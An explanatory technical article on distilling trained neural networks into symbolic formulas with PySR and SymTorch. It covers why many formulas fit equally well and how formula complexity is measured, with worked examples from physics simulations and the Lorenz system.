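# Choosing one formula to describe a trained neural network: non-uniqueness and measures of complexity

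## How a formula is fitted to a trained network

Symbolic distillation means fitting a closed-form formula to the inputs and outputs of a trained neural network, or of one component of it. That network or component is called the teacher network. A neural network is itself a kind of formula, but it has too many adjustable numbers for anyone to read. These numbers, called weights, range from thousands to billions, and training sets them by repeated small corrections on examples. A line of algebra with two or three variables may give nearly the same outputs, and a scientist can differentiate it, check its units, or compare it with known theory. Fidelity is how closely the formula reproduces the teacher network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct.

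The fitting method is symbolic regression, which searches for an equation's form and its constants together. Ordinary regression fixes the form in advance, such as a straight line, and searches only for the constants that fit best. The number of possible forms grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so no program tries them all.

The approach took its present shape in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The team trained graph networks, which treat particles as nodes and their interactions as edges, on simulated particles moving under known forces. They then fitted formulas to one part of the network at a time. One part takes the properties of two particles and outputs a short vector, the "message" from one to the other. The team recorded its inputs and outputs and gave them to Eureqa,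 a program that searches for formulas. For an inverse-square force, Eureqa returned mass times displacement over $r^3$, which is the inverse-square law in coordinate form. This worked mainly when training had forced the messages to be compact. When networks could spread the force over a hundred message components, the search mostly found nothing recognisable.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) automates the procedure for any component of a network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks. The package wraps the component, records its inputs and outputs, and runs the search. It can then replace the component with the chosen formula, and the rest of the network can still run and even continue training. A search on the force component of a graph network took about ten minutes on one Apple chip.

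### Queries

SymTorch's *SymbolicModel Demo* contains a case small enough to follow all the way through. It starts from 10,000 made-up data points with five inputs, $x_0$ to $x_4$, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an output that follows

$$y = x_0^2 + 3\sin(x_4) - 4$$

plus a little noise. The other three inputs do nothing. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units trains on 8,000 of these points.

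The next step is to collect queries, each consisting of one input to the teacher network and the output it returns. In the demo, the 8,000 training inputs go through the trained network again, and the network's outputs become the target of the search. The original $y$ values are not used again. Similarly, in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a small network to combine the probability forecasts of 15 language models, fitted formulas to that network's predictions, and brought in the real outcomes only afterwards, to score the formulas.

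The formula describes the network only in the region covered by the chosen query inputs. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) recommends inputs representative of the training distribution, and notes that the training set itself can be used.

To fit a formula to one component of a larger network, researchers record that component's own inputs and outputs. In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, Alford, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage network. The first stage condenses a short simulation of three planets into 20 summary numbers, and the second uses those numbers to predict how long the system will last before planets collide or escape. They sampled 10,000 input-output pairs from the second stage and searched for equations using only those pairs. Splitting the problem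 this way greatly reduces the search. If each of two nested functions has $N$ candidates, searching for both at once involves $N^2$ combinations, while fitting them separately involves only $2N$ candidates. With a billion candidates for each function, that is $10^{18}$ combinations compared with two billion candidates.

Alford and colleagues give several reasons for fitting a formula to the network's predictions rather than directly to the data. One is that these predictions mark roughly the limit of what is predictable in a chaotic system, so they may be a better target than the raw outcomes. The paper's results support this only in part. On planetary systems near orbital resonance, a direct search on the simulation data reached an error of 1.22 (in powers of ten of the survival time), compared with 1.34 for the equation distilled from the network and 1.12 for the network itself. The distilled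 equation was better than the direct search at sorting stable systems from unstable ones (81% against 78%), and it extrapolated better to systems of five planets.

### Expression trees and the operator set

A search program stores each formula as an expression tree, whose nodes are operators, variables and constants. The formula that the demo ends up reporting is $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$, and its tree looks like this:

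```
                +
           /         \
        +               ×
      /   \           /   \
    ×    -3.764     sin   2.636
   / \               |
 x0   sin            x4
       |
       x0
```

The user chooses beforehand which operations the formula may contain. SymTorch's default operator set contains addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential and the reciprocal. It has no subtraction or square, so the search adds a negative constant instead of subtracting and multiplies $x_0$ by itself instead of squaring it.

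The search has to approximate any function outside its operator set using the operators in it, and the approximation can be good. When the demo runs its search on the exact equation, with no network involved, one of the formulas it records has the quadratic $3.276x_4 - 0.708x_4^2$ in place of the sine and a mean squared error of 0.000065. A search without sine in its operator set might well have stopped at that formula.

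The program also scores each formula's complexity. By default, every operator, variable and constant counts as 1, according to PySR's *Features and Options*. The tree above has 11 nodes, so it would score 11. The demo counts a sine as 3 and a constant as 2, which raises the same tree's score to 17.

### The search loop

SymTorch searches for formulas with the open-source program PySR, which Alford and colleagues also used. PySR roughly imitates natural selection. By default, according to its *API Reference*, it keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each and repeats the following cycle in each population.

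1. It draws 15 formulas at random for a tournament and ranks them by a fitness that combines error with complexity. The fittest nearly always wins, with probability 0.982; otherwise the win passes down the ranking.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, by swapping an operator or a variable, nudging a constant, or adding or deleting a node. Occasionally it does a crossover instead, in which two formulas exchange branches of their trees.
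3. It accepts or rejects the result with a probability that depends on fitness. An accepted formula replaces the oldest member of the population, as *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes.

After a round of such cycles, PySR simplifies some formulas, for example turning $x + x + x$ into $3x$, and refits the constants in some with a standard numerical optimiser. A few formulas then migrate between populations, and the next round begins. The default is 100 rounds. According to PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, even a run of 40 rounds involves hundreds of thousands of mutations.

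The search would fail without refitting the constants. Suppose a population in the demo contains $x_0 + 2.251x_4 - 3.876$, whose mean squared error against the network is 0.0091. A mutation then replaces $x_4$ with $\sin(x_4)$, which brings the formula closer to the right form. With the old constants, however, the error rises to about 0.024, and the new formula would tend to lose its tournaments. After the optimiser changes the constants to 2.636 and −3.962, the error drops to 0.0063 and the new formula stays in the population.

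During the search, PySR keeps a "hall of fame" of the most accurate formula found so far at each level of complexity, up to a default maximum of 30. It also tracks how many formulas are at each level and steers the search away from crowded levels, so that both short and long formulas keep improving.

### The Pareto front

Fitting therefore produces a list of formulas. Deleting every formula for which another candidate is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and better in one of the two, leaves the Pareto front. The demo's front for the network has fifteen rows, four of which are shown here.

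| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error against the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $-2.238$ | 0.4828 |
| 9 | $x_0 + 2.251x_4 - 3.876$ | 0.0091 |
| 12 | $x_0 + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.962$ | 0.0063 |
| 17 | $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$ | 0.0013 |

A formula of complexity 15 with an error of 0.008 could not be on this list, because the row at 12 is simpler and more accurate. The top row is the best single constant, so its error is the variance of the network's outputs, and the other errors can be compared with it. The row at 9 accounts for 98.1% of the variance and the row at 17 for 99.7%. Both formulas have high fidelity, but one contains a sine and the other does not.

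The front contains the best formulas the search found, which need not be the best that exist. At complexity 19, the demo's front lists $0.817x_0^2 + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.736$, with an error of 0.00116. This formula has exactly the form of the equation behind the data, but PySR stored it inside two nested reciprocals, which cancel. Without them, its complexity is 17, the same as that of the $x_0\sin(x_0)$ formula in the last row of the table. Its error is smaller, so it would have replaced that formula on the front. PySR applies only a few simplification rules, and evidently none of them removed the reciprocals.

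The search is also random, so another run may give a different front. Douven ran the search 50 times on the same network and recorded which formulas recurred.

### What the formula is a formula of

A reader could take a formula such as $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$ to describe a law of the world (here, the equation that generated the data), the function the network computes (its map from inputs to outputs), or the network's mechanism (the internal steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs). A formula can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

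In the demo, the reported formula describes the network's function well but the law poorly. Its coefficient of $\sin(x_4)$ is 2.636, but the true value is 3. This error comes from the network, which had learned a slightly flattened version of the curve. When the search was run on the exact equation, it returned $x_0^2 + 3\sin(x_4) - 4$ with an error of about $10^{-14}$. The $x_0\sin(x_0)$ term, however, comes from the search, since a square fits the network slightly better at the same complexity.

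The gap between a network's function and the true law can be much wider. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and ran PySR on those predictions for five different samples of solar systems. PySR returned five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$ and did not depend on distance. As a control, they applied the same search to a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search returned Newton's law every time. This shows that the search can find the law when the predictions follow it. It does not show that each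 of the five formulas fits the transformer closely, and some of their strangeness may come from PySR fitting a messy function poorly.

A formula can also be more accurate than the network it was distilled from. Cranmer and colleagues distilled a network that predicts how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, then refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data. They left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. On the training clumps, the network had an average error of 0.0634, against 0.0811 for the formula. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to only 0.0892. The outputs of the two must therefore differ by at least 0.05 on average on the excluded clumps, and a strict test of fidelity to the network would count that difference against the formula, even though the formula was more accurate there.

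A formula that matches a network's outputs need not describe how the network computes them. The demo's network consists of ReLU units, each of which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. No part of it computes a sine, even if a sine describes the overall shape well. Tan and colleagues encountered a subtler case in their graph networks. The component that handles pairs of particles may output forces, which a later component divides by mass, or accelerations, which the later component passes on unchanged. Both mechanisms give the same predictions and therefore the same formula when it is fitted to the whole network, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

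A good fit does not single out one formula, even when the formula only has to describe the function the network computes. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran PySR on its answers. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ was on the Pareto front, but PySR's selection score, which weighs accuracy gained against complexity added, favored a longer expression with a sine and two reciprocals. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that the model mostly adds correctly and makes some systematic errors. A different selection rule, applied to the same front, could have led them to report plain addition.

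## Three ways in which formulas can be equally good

Formulas can tie because they are different functions with similar errors, like the plain sum and the longer expression that Tan and colleagues fitted to Llama's arithmetic. They can also tie because they are the same function written differently. And when researchers fit formulas to the parts of a network, different sets of formulas can combine into the same overall function. More queries help with some of these ties but not others, so it is useful to know which kind has occurred.

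### One function written in several ways

The formulas $\theta x$ and $x/\theta$, where $\theta$ is a constant that the search fits, can describe the same function. If the teacher network doubles its input, the search will set $\theta$ to 2 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second, and the two will agree at every input. Some formulas also have more constants than they need. In $\theta_1 e^{x+\theta_2}$, raising $\theta_2$ has the same effect as scaling up $\theta_1$, so $2e^x$ equals $e^{x+\ln 2}$, and infinitely many other pairs of constants give the same curve.

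Reordering a formula produces more expression trees for the same function. The SymTorch demo's formula, $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$, is a sum of three terms, which can be ordered and bracketed in 12 ways. Each of the two products can also be written in either order, which makes 48 trees, all with 11 nodes. Other rewritings change the number of nodes, and so the formula's measured complexity.

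*The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) measured how often a search runs into such copies. In one test, on data about flow in rough pipes, 60 to 80% of the expressions an evolutionary search visited were distinct as written, but only 20 to 40% were distinct after simplification. To avoid this waste, the program in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) stores expressions in an equality graph, a data structure that groups equivalent forms together. The program alters a stored expression, checks whether the result is already in the graph, and if not, adds it along with its equivalent forms.

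No such program can catch every duplicate. Two formulas are equal if their difference is zero everywhere, which is easy to check for polynomials by multiplying everything out and comparing coefficients. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can check this for every expression built from a variable, the rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ using addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential and the absolute value. This is roughly because $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, so expressions with a sine can encode equations about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has a solution. The theorem does not imply that any particular pair of short formulas is hard to compare, and most pairs that come out of a search are easy.

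In practice, researchers use two imperfect checks. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for recovering known equations, compared them:

- The symbolic check asks SymPy, a computer algebra program, to simplify the difference or the ratio of two formulas to a constant. If SymPy succeeds, the formulas match. If it fails or runs out of time, they may still match, so this check can miss true equivalences and gives a lower bound on the number of matches.
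- The numerical check evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points, with each input between −100 and 100, and tests whether the difference or the ratio stays constant. This check can accept formulas that are not equivalent, so it gives an upper bound.

The numerical check can match two different formulas. For example, $x$ and $x + e^{-(1000x)^2}$ differ only in a spike at zero, less than 0.01 wide, which 1,000 random points would miss about 95% of the time. Rounding can also make the check reject a true match. Kahlmeyer and colleagues say this never happens, but that holds only in exact arithmetic. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, $(e^x + 1) - e^x$ evaluates to 1 for small $x$ and to 0 once $x$ is above about 37, so the check would reject its match with the constant 1.

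On formulas from the Feynman physics lectures, both checks were right every time. The benchmark uses the numerical check because it took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 2.55 for the symbolic one. However, the test was easy. SymPy itself had produced the equivalent versions, with operations such as expanding and factoring, and the non-equivalent versions had a large change, $x_0 + 1$ in place of $x_0$. The benchmark also counts formulas as a match if they differ only by a constant offset or factor, as $x^2$ and $3x^2$ do. This is too lenient for distillation, since $3x^2$ would have very low fidelity to a network that computes $x^2$.

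If two formulas express the same function, no number of queries can distinguish them, and predicting the network's outputs doesn't require it. Some formulas, though, are equal only for certain inputs. For example, $\log(x^2)$ and $2\log x$ are equal for positive $x$, but only the first is defined at $x = -1$. Queries that use only positive inputs can't distinguish these two formulas.

### Different functions that agree on the queries

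Suppose a teacher network computes $\sin x$ exactly, and all the queries lie between −1 and 1. The formula $x - x^3/6$, the start of the sine's Taylor series, is off by at most about 0.008 in that range. At $x = 3$, it is off by about 1.6, because the sine is 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5.

Two formulas can give similar outputs even when they are written differently. *Quantifying Behavioural Distance Between Mathematical Expressions* (Mežnar, Džeroski and Todorovski, 2024) compares the sine with its Taylor polynomials between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, using both the average gap between the outputs and the number of edits needed to turn one expression tree into the other.

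| Formula | Edits from $\sin x$ | Average gap from $\sin x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 0.15 |
| $x - x^3/6$ | 7 | 0.013 |
| $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ | 15 | 0.00057 |

The better the imitation, the further its tree is from the original's. This is a problem for a search like PySR's, which makes small changes to trees. If the search has found a good polynomial, the sine may be many mutations away and would lower the error only slightly.

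The near-equivalent set makes "about as good" precise. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for any kind of model. Let $F$ be the set of candidates, $L(f)$ the error of candidate $f$ on the data, and $\hat f$ the candidate with the smallest error. For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the near-equivalent set is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

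They call it the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman had borrowed the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. When the candidates form a finite list, the size of the set can be a count of its members, but rewritten duplicates inflate a count of formulas unless someone removes them first.

The set depends on the tolerance and on the range of the queries, as a small example shows. The teacher is again $\sin x$, and the candidates are $\sin x$ and three polynomials. The search would refit the polynomials' constants for each range, so the table gives the root-mean-square error after refitting, for queries spread evenly over the range.

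| Formula | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 | −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ax$ | 0.024 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| $ax + bx^3$ | 0.00031 | 0.054 | 0.55 |
| $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$ | 0.0000019 | 0.0032 | 0.18 |
| $\sin x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the narrowest range, only the sine and the longest polynomial are within a tolerance of 0.0001. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 adds the cubic, and raising it to 0.05 adds the straight line. By definition, a larger tolerance never removes a formula. With the tolerance held at 0.05, widening the range to ±3 reduces the set from four formulas to two, and at ±6 only the sine remains. The original $x - x^3/6$ has an error of 0.51 on the middle range, about nine times that of the refitted cubic, so a formula with a large error may only need new constants.

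A wider range does not always help, because it may only add queries where the candidates agree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. At $x = 100$, the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, a difference that slight noise would hide. At $x = 0.1$, the two formulas give 0.01 and about −2.3. One query near zero therefore distinguishes them better than thousands at large $x$. In general, the most useful query is the one on which the remaining candidates differ most.

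We can evaluate a teacher network at any input, which real experiments rarely allow. But outside the range of its training data, its outputs may not be worth describing. A ReLU network trained on a sine between −1 and 1 eventually continues in straight lines on either side, so at $x = 30$ it will match neither the sine nor the cubic. Testing there could rule out both formulas, even though both describe the network well where anyone would use it. The network's errors also limit what we can learn about the true law inside the training range. If the network misses the sine by 0.03, we cannot use it to determine which of two formulas that differ by 0.008 is the true law.

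Real data produce the same kind of tie. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* fitted formulas to measurements of how much isobutane gas a porous solid holds at pressure $p$. The accepted law is a sum of two fractions, $\frac{c_1p}{c_2+p} + \frac{c_3p}{c_4+p}$. PySR found the single fraction $\frac{c_1p+c_2}{c_3+p}$, which fits the measurements about as well. But as the pressure falls to zero, the single fraction approaches $c_2/c_3$. It should approach zero, because at zero pressure there is no gas to hold. Physical knowledge can rule out a formula like this without a new measurement. For the more complicated datasets, though, several different formulas satisfied the physical constraints with similar accuracy and complexity.

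If the formulas in a near-equivalent set all resemble one another, the choice between them hardly matters. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) describes when this happens. It compares formulas by description length, a score that combines a formula's length with its errors. When the data are good enough to recover the true formula, every formula that scores close to the best resembles the true one. Near the point where recovery starts to fail, the set contains many formulas that describe the same data in conflicting ways. The size of the set is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how serious the ambiguity is.

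### One whole divided differently into parts

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two components. One depends on $x$ and $y$, the other on $y$ and $z$:

$$f(x,y,z) = g(x,y) + h(y,z).$$

Now take any function $t(y)$ of the shared variable, add it to the first component and subtract it from the second. The total is unchanged, because

$$(g + t) + (h - t) = g + h.$$

There are infinitely many choices of $t$, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the same $f$. They all give exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries to the whole network can distinguish them. Every such division comes from some choice of $t$. If $g' + h'$ is another division of $f$, then $g - g' = h' - h$. The left side does not involve $z$ and the right side does not involve $x$, so both must be a function of $y$ alone. When the components share no variable, $t$ can only be a constant, so the division is unique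 up to a constant.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression*, prove a version of this for any operation that, like addition, can be reordered, regrouped and undone. With multiplication, one component gains a factor $t(y)$ and the other loses it. Their method picks one division by holding variables at chosen constants. For $f = xy + yz + y^2$, holding $x$ and $z$ at 0 gives the parts $xy$ and $yz + y^2$. Holding $x$ at 1 instead gives $xy - y$ and $yz + y^2 + y$. Both divisions are correct, and they differ only because a different constant was chosen for $x$.

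#### Forces or accelerations

The graph networks of Tan and colleagues are a physically meaningful example of this. An edge component produces the messages between particles. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a node component computes that particle's acceleration from the total. Both components take the mass $m_1$ of the receiving particle as an input, so $m_1$ is a shared variable.

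For gravity-like attraction, the force on a receiving particle of mass $m_1$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, and the particle's acceleration is proportional to $m_2/r^2$. The edge component can output either without changing the predictions, and its formula contains $m_1$ only if it outputs the force. In the simulations with $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ attraction, the formulas that Tan and colleagues recovered from the messages contained $m_2$ but not $m_1$, so the messages were accelerations. In their simulation of electric charges, one recovered formula contained the product of the two charges and no mass, which is the form of the force in that simulation. The edge component could therefore be called "the force law" in the charge simulation but not in the others.

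The messages can also mix directions. Suppose two neighbours send messages $e_1$ and $e_2$. The node component receives only their sum, yet the acceleration it outputs must be the sum of what each neighbour would cause alone. The node component therefore has to be linear in the message. If a message has as many components as the force, any invertible matrix can multiply the messages as long as the node component applies the inverse. For a spring, one recovered message was

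$$\left(\tfrac{1}{r} - 0.9995\right)(1.856\,\Delta x + 0.886\,\Delta y) + 0.032,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the particles' separations in the two directions. The factor $1/r - 1$ belongs to the spring law. The numbers 1.856 and 0.886 belong to this particular network's way of mixing the directions, and nobody should read them as physical constants.

Recording the edge component's own inputs and outputs shows what that component computes in that network, and this is how Tan and colleagues could see that $m_1$ was missing. But another network with the same predictions could divide the calculation differently, so the recording does not establish the division as a fact about physics.

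#### The Lorenz system in other coordinates

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos: three short equations whose solution traces a two-lobed shape without ever repeating. With the constants that Tan and colleagues used, they are

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - 2.7z,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The researchers hid the three variables by mixing them linearly into ten observed ones. They then trained a network with three stages. A linear encoder compresses the ten observations to three numbers, a small network predicts how those three numbers change, and a linear decoder converts the prediction back to ten dimensions.

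The data don't determine which three numbers the encoder should use. For any invertible 3-by-3 matrix $M$, the encoder can multiply its output by $M$, the middle network can work in the new coordinates, and the decoder can undo the change. Training included a small penalty on large internal values, which discourages some rescalings, but a rotation leaves the penalty unchanged.

The distilled equations accordingly look nothing like Lorenz's. Multiplied out and rounded, the first one is

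$$-9.05x_0 + 9.97x_1 + 13.67x_2 + 0.82x_1^2 - 0.14x_2^2 + 0.50x_0x_1 + 0.14x_0x_2 + 0.41x_1x_2 - 4.99.$$

It has nine terms, while the longest original equation has three. Yet the three distilled equations account for 99.8% of the variance in the observed rates of change, and when Tan and colleagues mapped the equations' solution back to the original coordinates, the two lobes reappeared. Across 200 new trajectories, the equations even predicted better than the network they came from.

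The other two distilled equations also contain small terms with three variables multiplied together, such as $x_1x_2^2$, which the change of coordinates cannot explain. The original equations contain products of at most two variables, and a linear change of coordinates cannot raise that number, so these terms must come from errors in the network or the search. A researcher could look for the coordinates that give the shortest equations, but this would be a preference for short formulas, since the network's predictions are the same in all coordinates.

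### What more queries can settle

If two formulas built from addition, multiplication, sine and the exponential agree exactly on every query in a region, however small, they agree everywhere. This follows from a theorem about analytic functions, which are those that equal their own Taylor series near every point. So the sine and its imitations tie only because of the tolerance. The tolerance can never be zero in practice, because computer arithmetic has rounding error. Between −1 and 1, for example, a polynomial with terms up to $x^7$ can match the sine to within about 0.000000006 on average, which is less than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for outputs near 1.

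The theorem also needs inputs that vary independently. For their graph networks, Tan and colleagues gave the search $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and a distance $r$ calculated as $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2} + 0.01$. The search can therefore write $\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2$ or $(r - 0.01)^2$, which are different functions of three free variables but are equal for every pair of particles.

Dependence of this kind is the central difficulty when the target is a differential equation, because the function $u$ and its derivatives all come from one solution. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) starts with a solitary water wave that keeps its shape as it moves at speed $c$. The wave satisfies the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which is $u_t = -6uu_x - u_{xxx}$ in the sign convention for a raised wave, where $u_t$ is the rate of change in time and $u_x$ is the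 slope in space. It also satisfies $u_t = -cu_x$, which describes anything that moves at speed $c$ without changing shape. Both equations hold exactly everywhere and at all times, so measuring the same wave more densely can't distinguish them. Measuring a second wave of a different height would, because taller waves travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, whereas all waves travel at the same speed under the other.

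Scholl and colleagues turn this into a general test for uniqueness. Let $g = (g_1, \ldots, g_k)$ be the ingredients the equation may use, such as $u$ and $u_x$, and let $V$ be the class of functions allowed on the right-hand side, closed under addition and subtraction. Suppose some $F$ in $V$ satisfies $u_t = F(g)$. Then $F$ is the only such function in $V$ if and only if no nonzero $H$ in $V$ satisfies $H(g) = 0$ throughout the solution. If such an $H$ exists, $F + H$ also satisfies the equation. Conversely, if a different function $G$ in $V$ satisfies the equation, then $F - G$ is such an $H$.

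What the test demands depends on how many kinds of formula the class allows.

| Right-hand sides allowed | When the solution fixes the equation |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exactly when no ingredient is a linear combination of the others |
| Polynomial, for a solution $u$ that itself satisfies a polynomial equation | Exactly when there are no more ingredients than variables (time and space) and, at some point, the ingredients' matrix of derivatives has full rank |
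| Analytic | Whenever that matrix has full rank at some point, and sometimes otherwise |
| Any continuous or smooth function | Only when the ingredients' values come arbitrarily close to every possible combination |

The last condition almost never holds, because a continuous function can take any shape away from the solution. Enlarging the class of formulas can remove uniqueness even for $u = \sin t$. Among linear equations for $u_{tt}$ in terms of $u$ and $u_t$, only $u_{tt} = -u$ fits. If polynomials are allowed, $H = u^2 + u_t^2 - 1$ is zero on the solution, so $u_{tt} = -u + (u^2 + u_t^2 - 1)$ fits too. Adding variables can also remove uniqueness. If the equation for the third derivative can use $u$, $u_t$ and $u_{tt}$, even the linear equation is not unique, because $u + u_{tt} = 0$ and any multiple of it can be added.

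These results assume perfect data. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) extend them to noisy data in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*. For linear equations, they put the measured terms of the equation into the columns of a matrix and compute the ratio of its smallest to its largest singular value (roughly, the least and the most the matrix stretches a vector). Without noise, the ratio is zero exactly when the columns are linearly dependent, meaning the equation is not unique. Noise shifts each singular value by at most the size $\epsilon$ of the total error in the matrix, which gives an upper bound on the ratio for non-unique equations and a lower bound for unique ones.

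Suppose the largest singular value is 1 and, if the equation is unique, the smallest is at least 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a non-unique equation gives a ratio of at most 0.020 and a unique one at least 0.078, so the measured ratio distinguishes the two cases. With $\epsilon = 0.06$, the bounds become 0.064 and 0.038, so a measured ratio of 0.05 is compatible with both.

In simulations with a few known equations, the linear test recognised unique equations until the noise level reached $10^{-1}$, but non-unique ones only up to about $10^{-5}$, and then only with the more accurate ways of estimating derivatives. A companion test for polynomial and analytic equations worked only up to $10^{-6}$ for unique equations and $10^{-9}$ for non-unique ones, because it needs further derivatives, which amplify the noise. Both tests tolerate less noise for non-unique equations because non-uniqueness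 requires a singular value of exactly zero, and almost any noise makes it positive. Noise can thus make an ambiguous equation look unique. How well the thresholds prevent this depends on how accurately the user can estimate their constants, such as the true largest singular value, which are usually unknown.

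## Measuring how complex a formula is

When several formulas fit a teacher network about equally well, researchers usually report a simple one, so they need a numerical measure of simplicity. PySR uses the node count by default, but there are many other measures, and Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, calls the definition of complexity "largely arbitrary". The choice still affects the result, because a new definition can change which formulas count as simpler than others, and therefore which ones are on the Pareto front.

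### Counting the parts of a tree

Most measures in use are kinds of structural complexity, which means that they depend on how someone has written the formula.

- The node count gives every operator, variable and constant a value of 1.
- The depth is the number of layers in the tree.
- The number of fitted constants ignores everything else in the formula.
- A weighted node count gives some kinds of node a value above 1. The table below uses the weights from the SymTorch demo, which are 3 for a sine and 2 for a constant.
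- The subtree sum adds up the node counts of all the subtrees, from the whole tree down to each single leaf. Vladislavleva (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming*, uses this measure under the name "expressional complexity". A node deep in the tree belongs to many subtrees, so a nested formula scores higher than a flat one of the same size.

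The last column of the table gives the order of nonlinearity, which estimates how far a formula's output departs from a straight line. The first two formulas come from the demo's Pareto front, and all inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Formula | Nodes | Depth | Fitted constants | Weighted nodes | Subtree sum | Order of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 + 2.251x_4 - 3.876$ | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
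| $x_0\sin(x_0) + 2.636\sin(x_4) - 3.764$ | 11 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 34 | 6 |
| $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ | 5 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| $\sin(\sin(x_1 + x_2))$ | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 35 |

The linear formula in the first row has more nodes than either of the last two. All three score 9 with the demo's weights, although their orders of nonlinearity are 1, 5 and 35.

The last two formulas consist of the same nodes: two sines, an addition, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Any measure that only adds up values for nodes therefore gives them the same score, whatever the weights. Yet a reader can study $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ one variable at a time, but not the nested formula.

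Depth and the subtree sum do separate these two, but they depend on where the brackets go. The tree for $(x_0 - 3.876) + 2.251x_4$ has three layers and a subtree sum of 17. Written as $(x_0 + 2.251x_4) - 3.876$, the same formula has four layers and a subtree sum of 19. For each formula, the table uses the bracketing with the fewest layers.

### Order of nonlinearity

The degree of a polynomial is a natural measure of how nonlinear it is. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of Nonlinearity as a Complexity Measure*, extend this to other functions by asking what degree of polynomial would imitate them to a given precision. Finding that polynomial for a function of many variables is slow, so the method works up the expression tree one node at a time. Vladislavleva gives these rules:

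- A constant has order 0 and a variable has order 1.
- A sum or difference has the larger of its two parts' orders.
- A product has the sum of its parts' orders.
- A function such as sine has the order of its argument multiplied by $n$. Here $n$ is the lowest degree at which a Chebyshev polynomial (a standard type of approximation) stays within a set tolerance of the function, over the range of values that the argument takes on the data.
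- A quotient has the order of the numerator plus $n$ times the order of the denominator, where $n$ is the degree needed to imitate $1/x$ over the denominator's range.

The value of 35 in the table is calculated with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has order 1 and ranges from 0 to 2. Approximating a sine over that range takes a polynomial of degree 7, so the inner sine, $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$, has order 7. Its values range from 0 to 1, where degree 5 is enough to approximate the outer sine, so the total order is $7 \times 5 = 35$. In $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$, each sine has order 5, and so does the sum.

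These numbers depend on the tolerance and the range of the data. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which Vladislavleva used in the searches, the value of 35 falls to 20. If $x$ runs from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the order of $\sin x$ rises from 5 to 9.

The measure describes a formula's behaviour, but it also depends partly on how the formula is written. For $x$ between 1 and 2, Vladislavleva gives $x/x$ an order of 6, while the constant 1 has order 0. On inputs from 0 to 4, the rules give $\sin(e^x)$ an order of 430, though a polynomial of degree 76 can approximate it directly. Vladislavleva wanted this overestimate because it steers the search towards simplified expressions.

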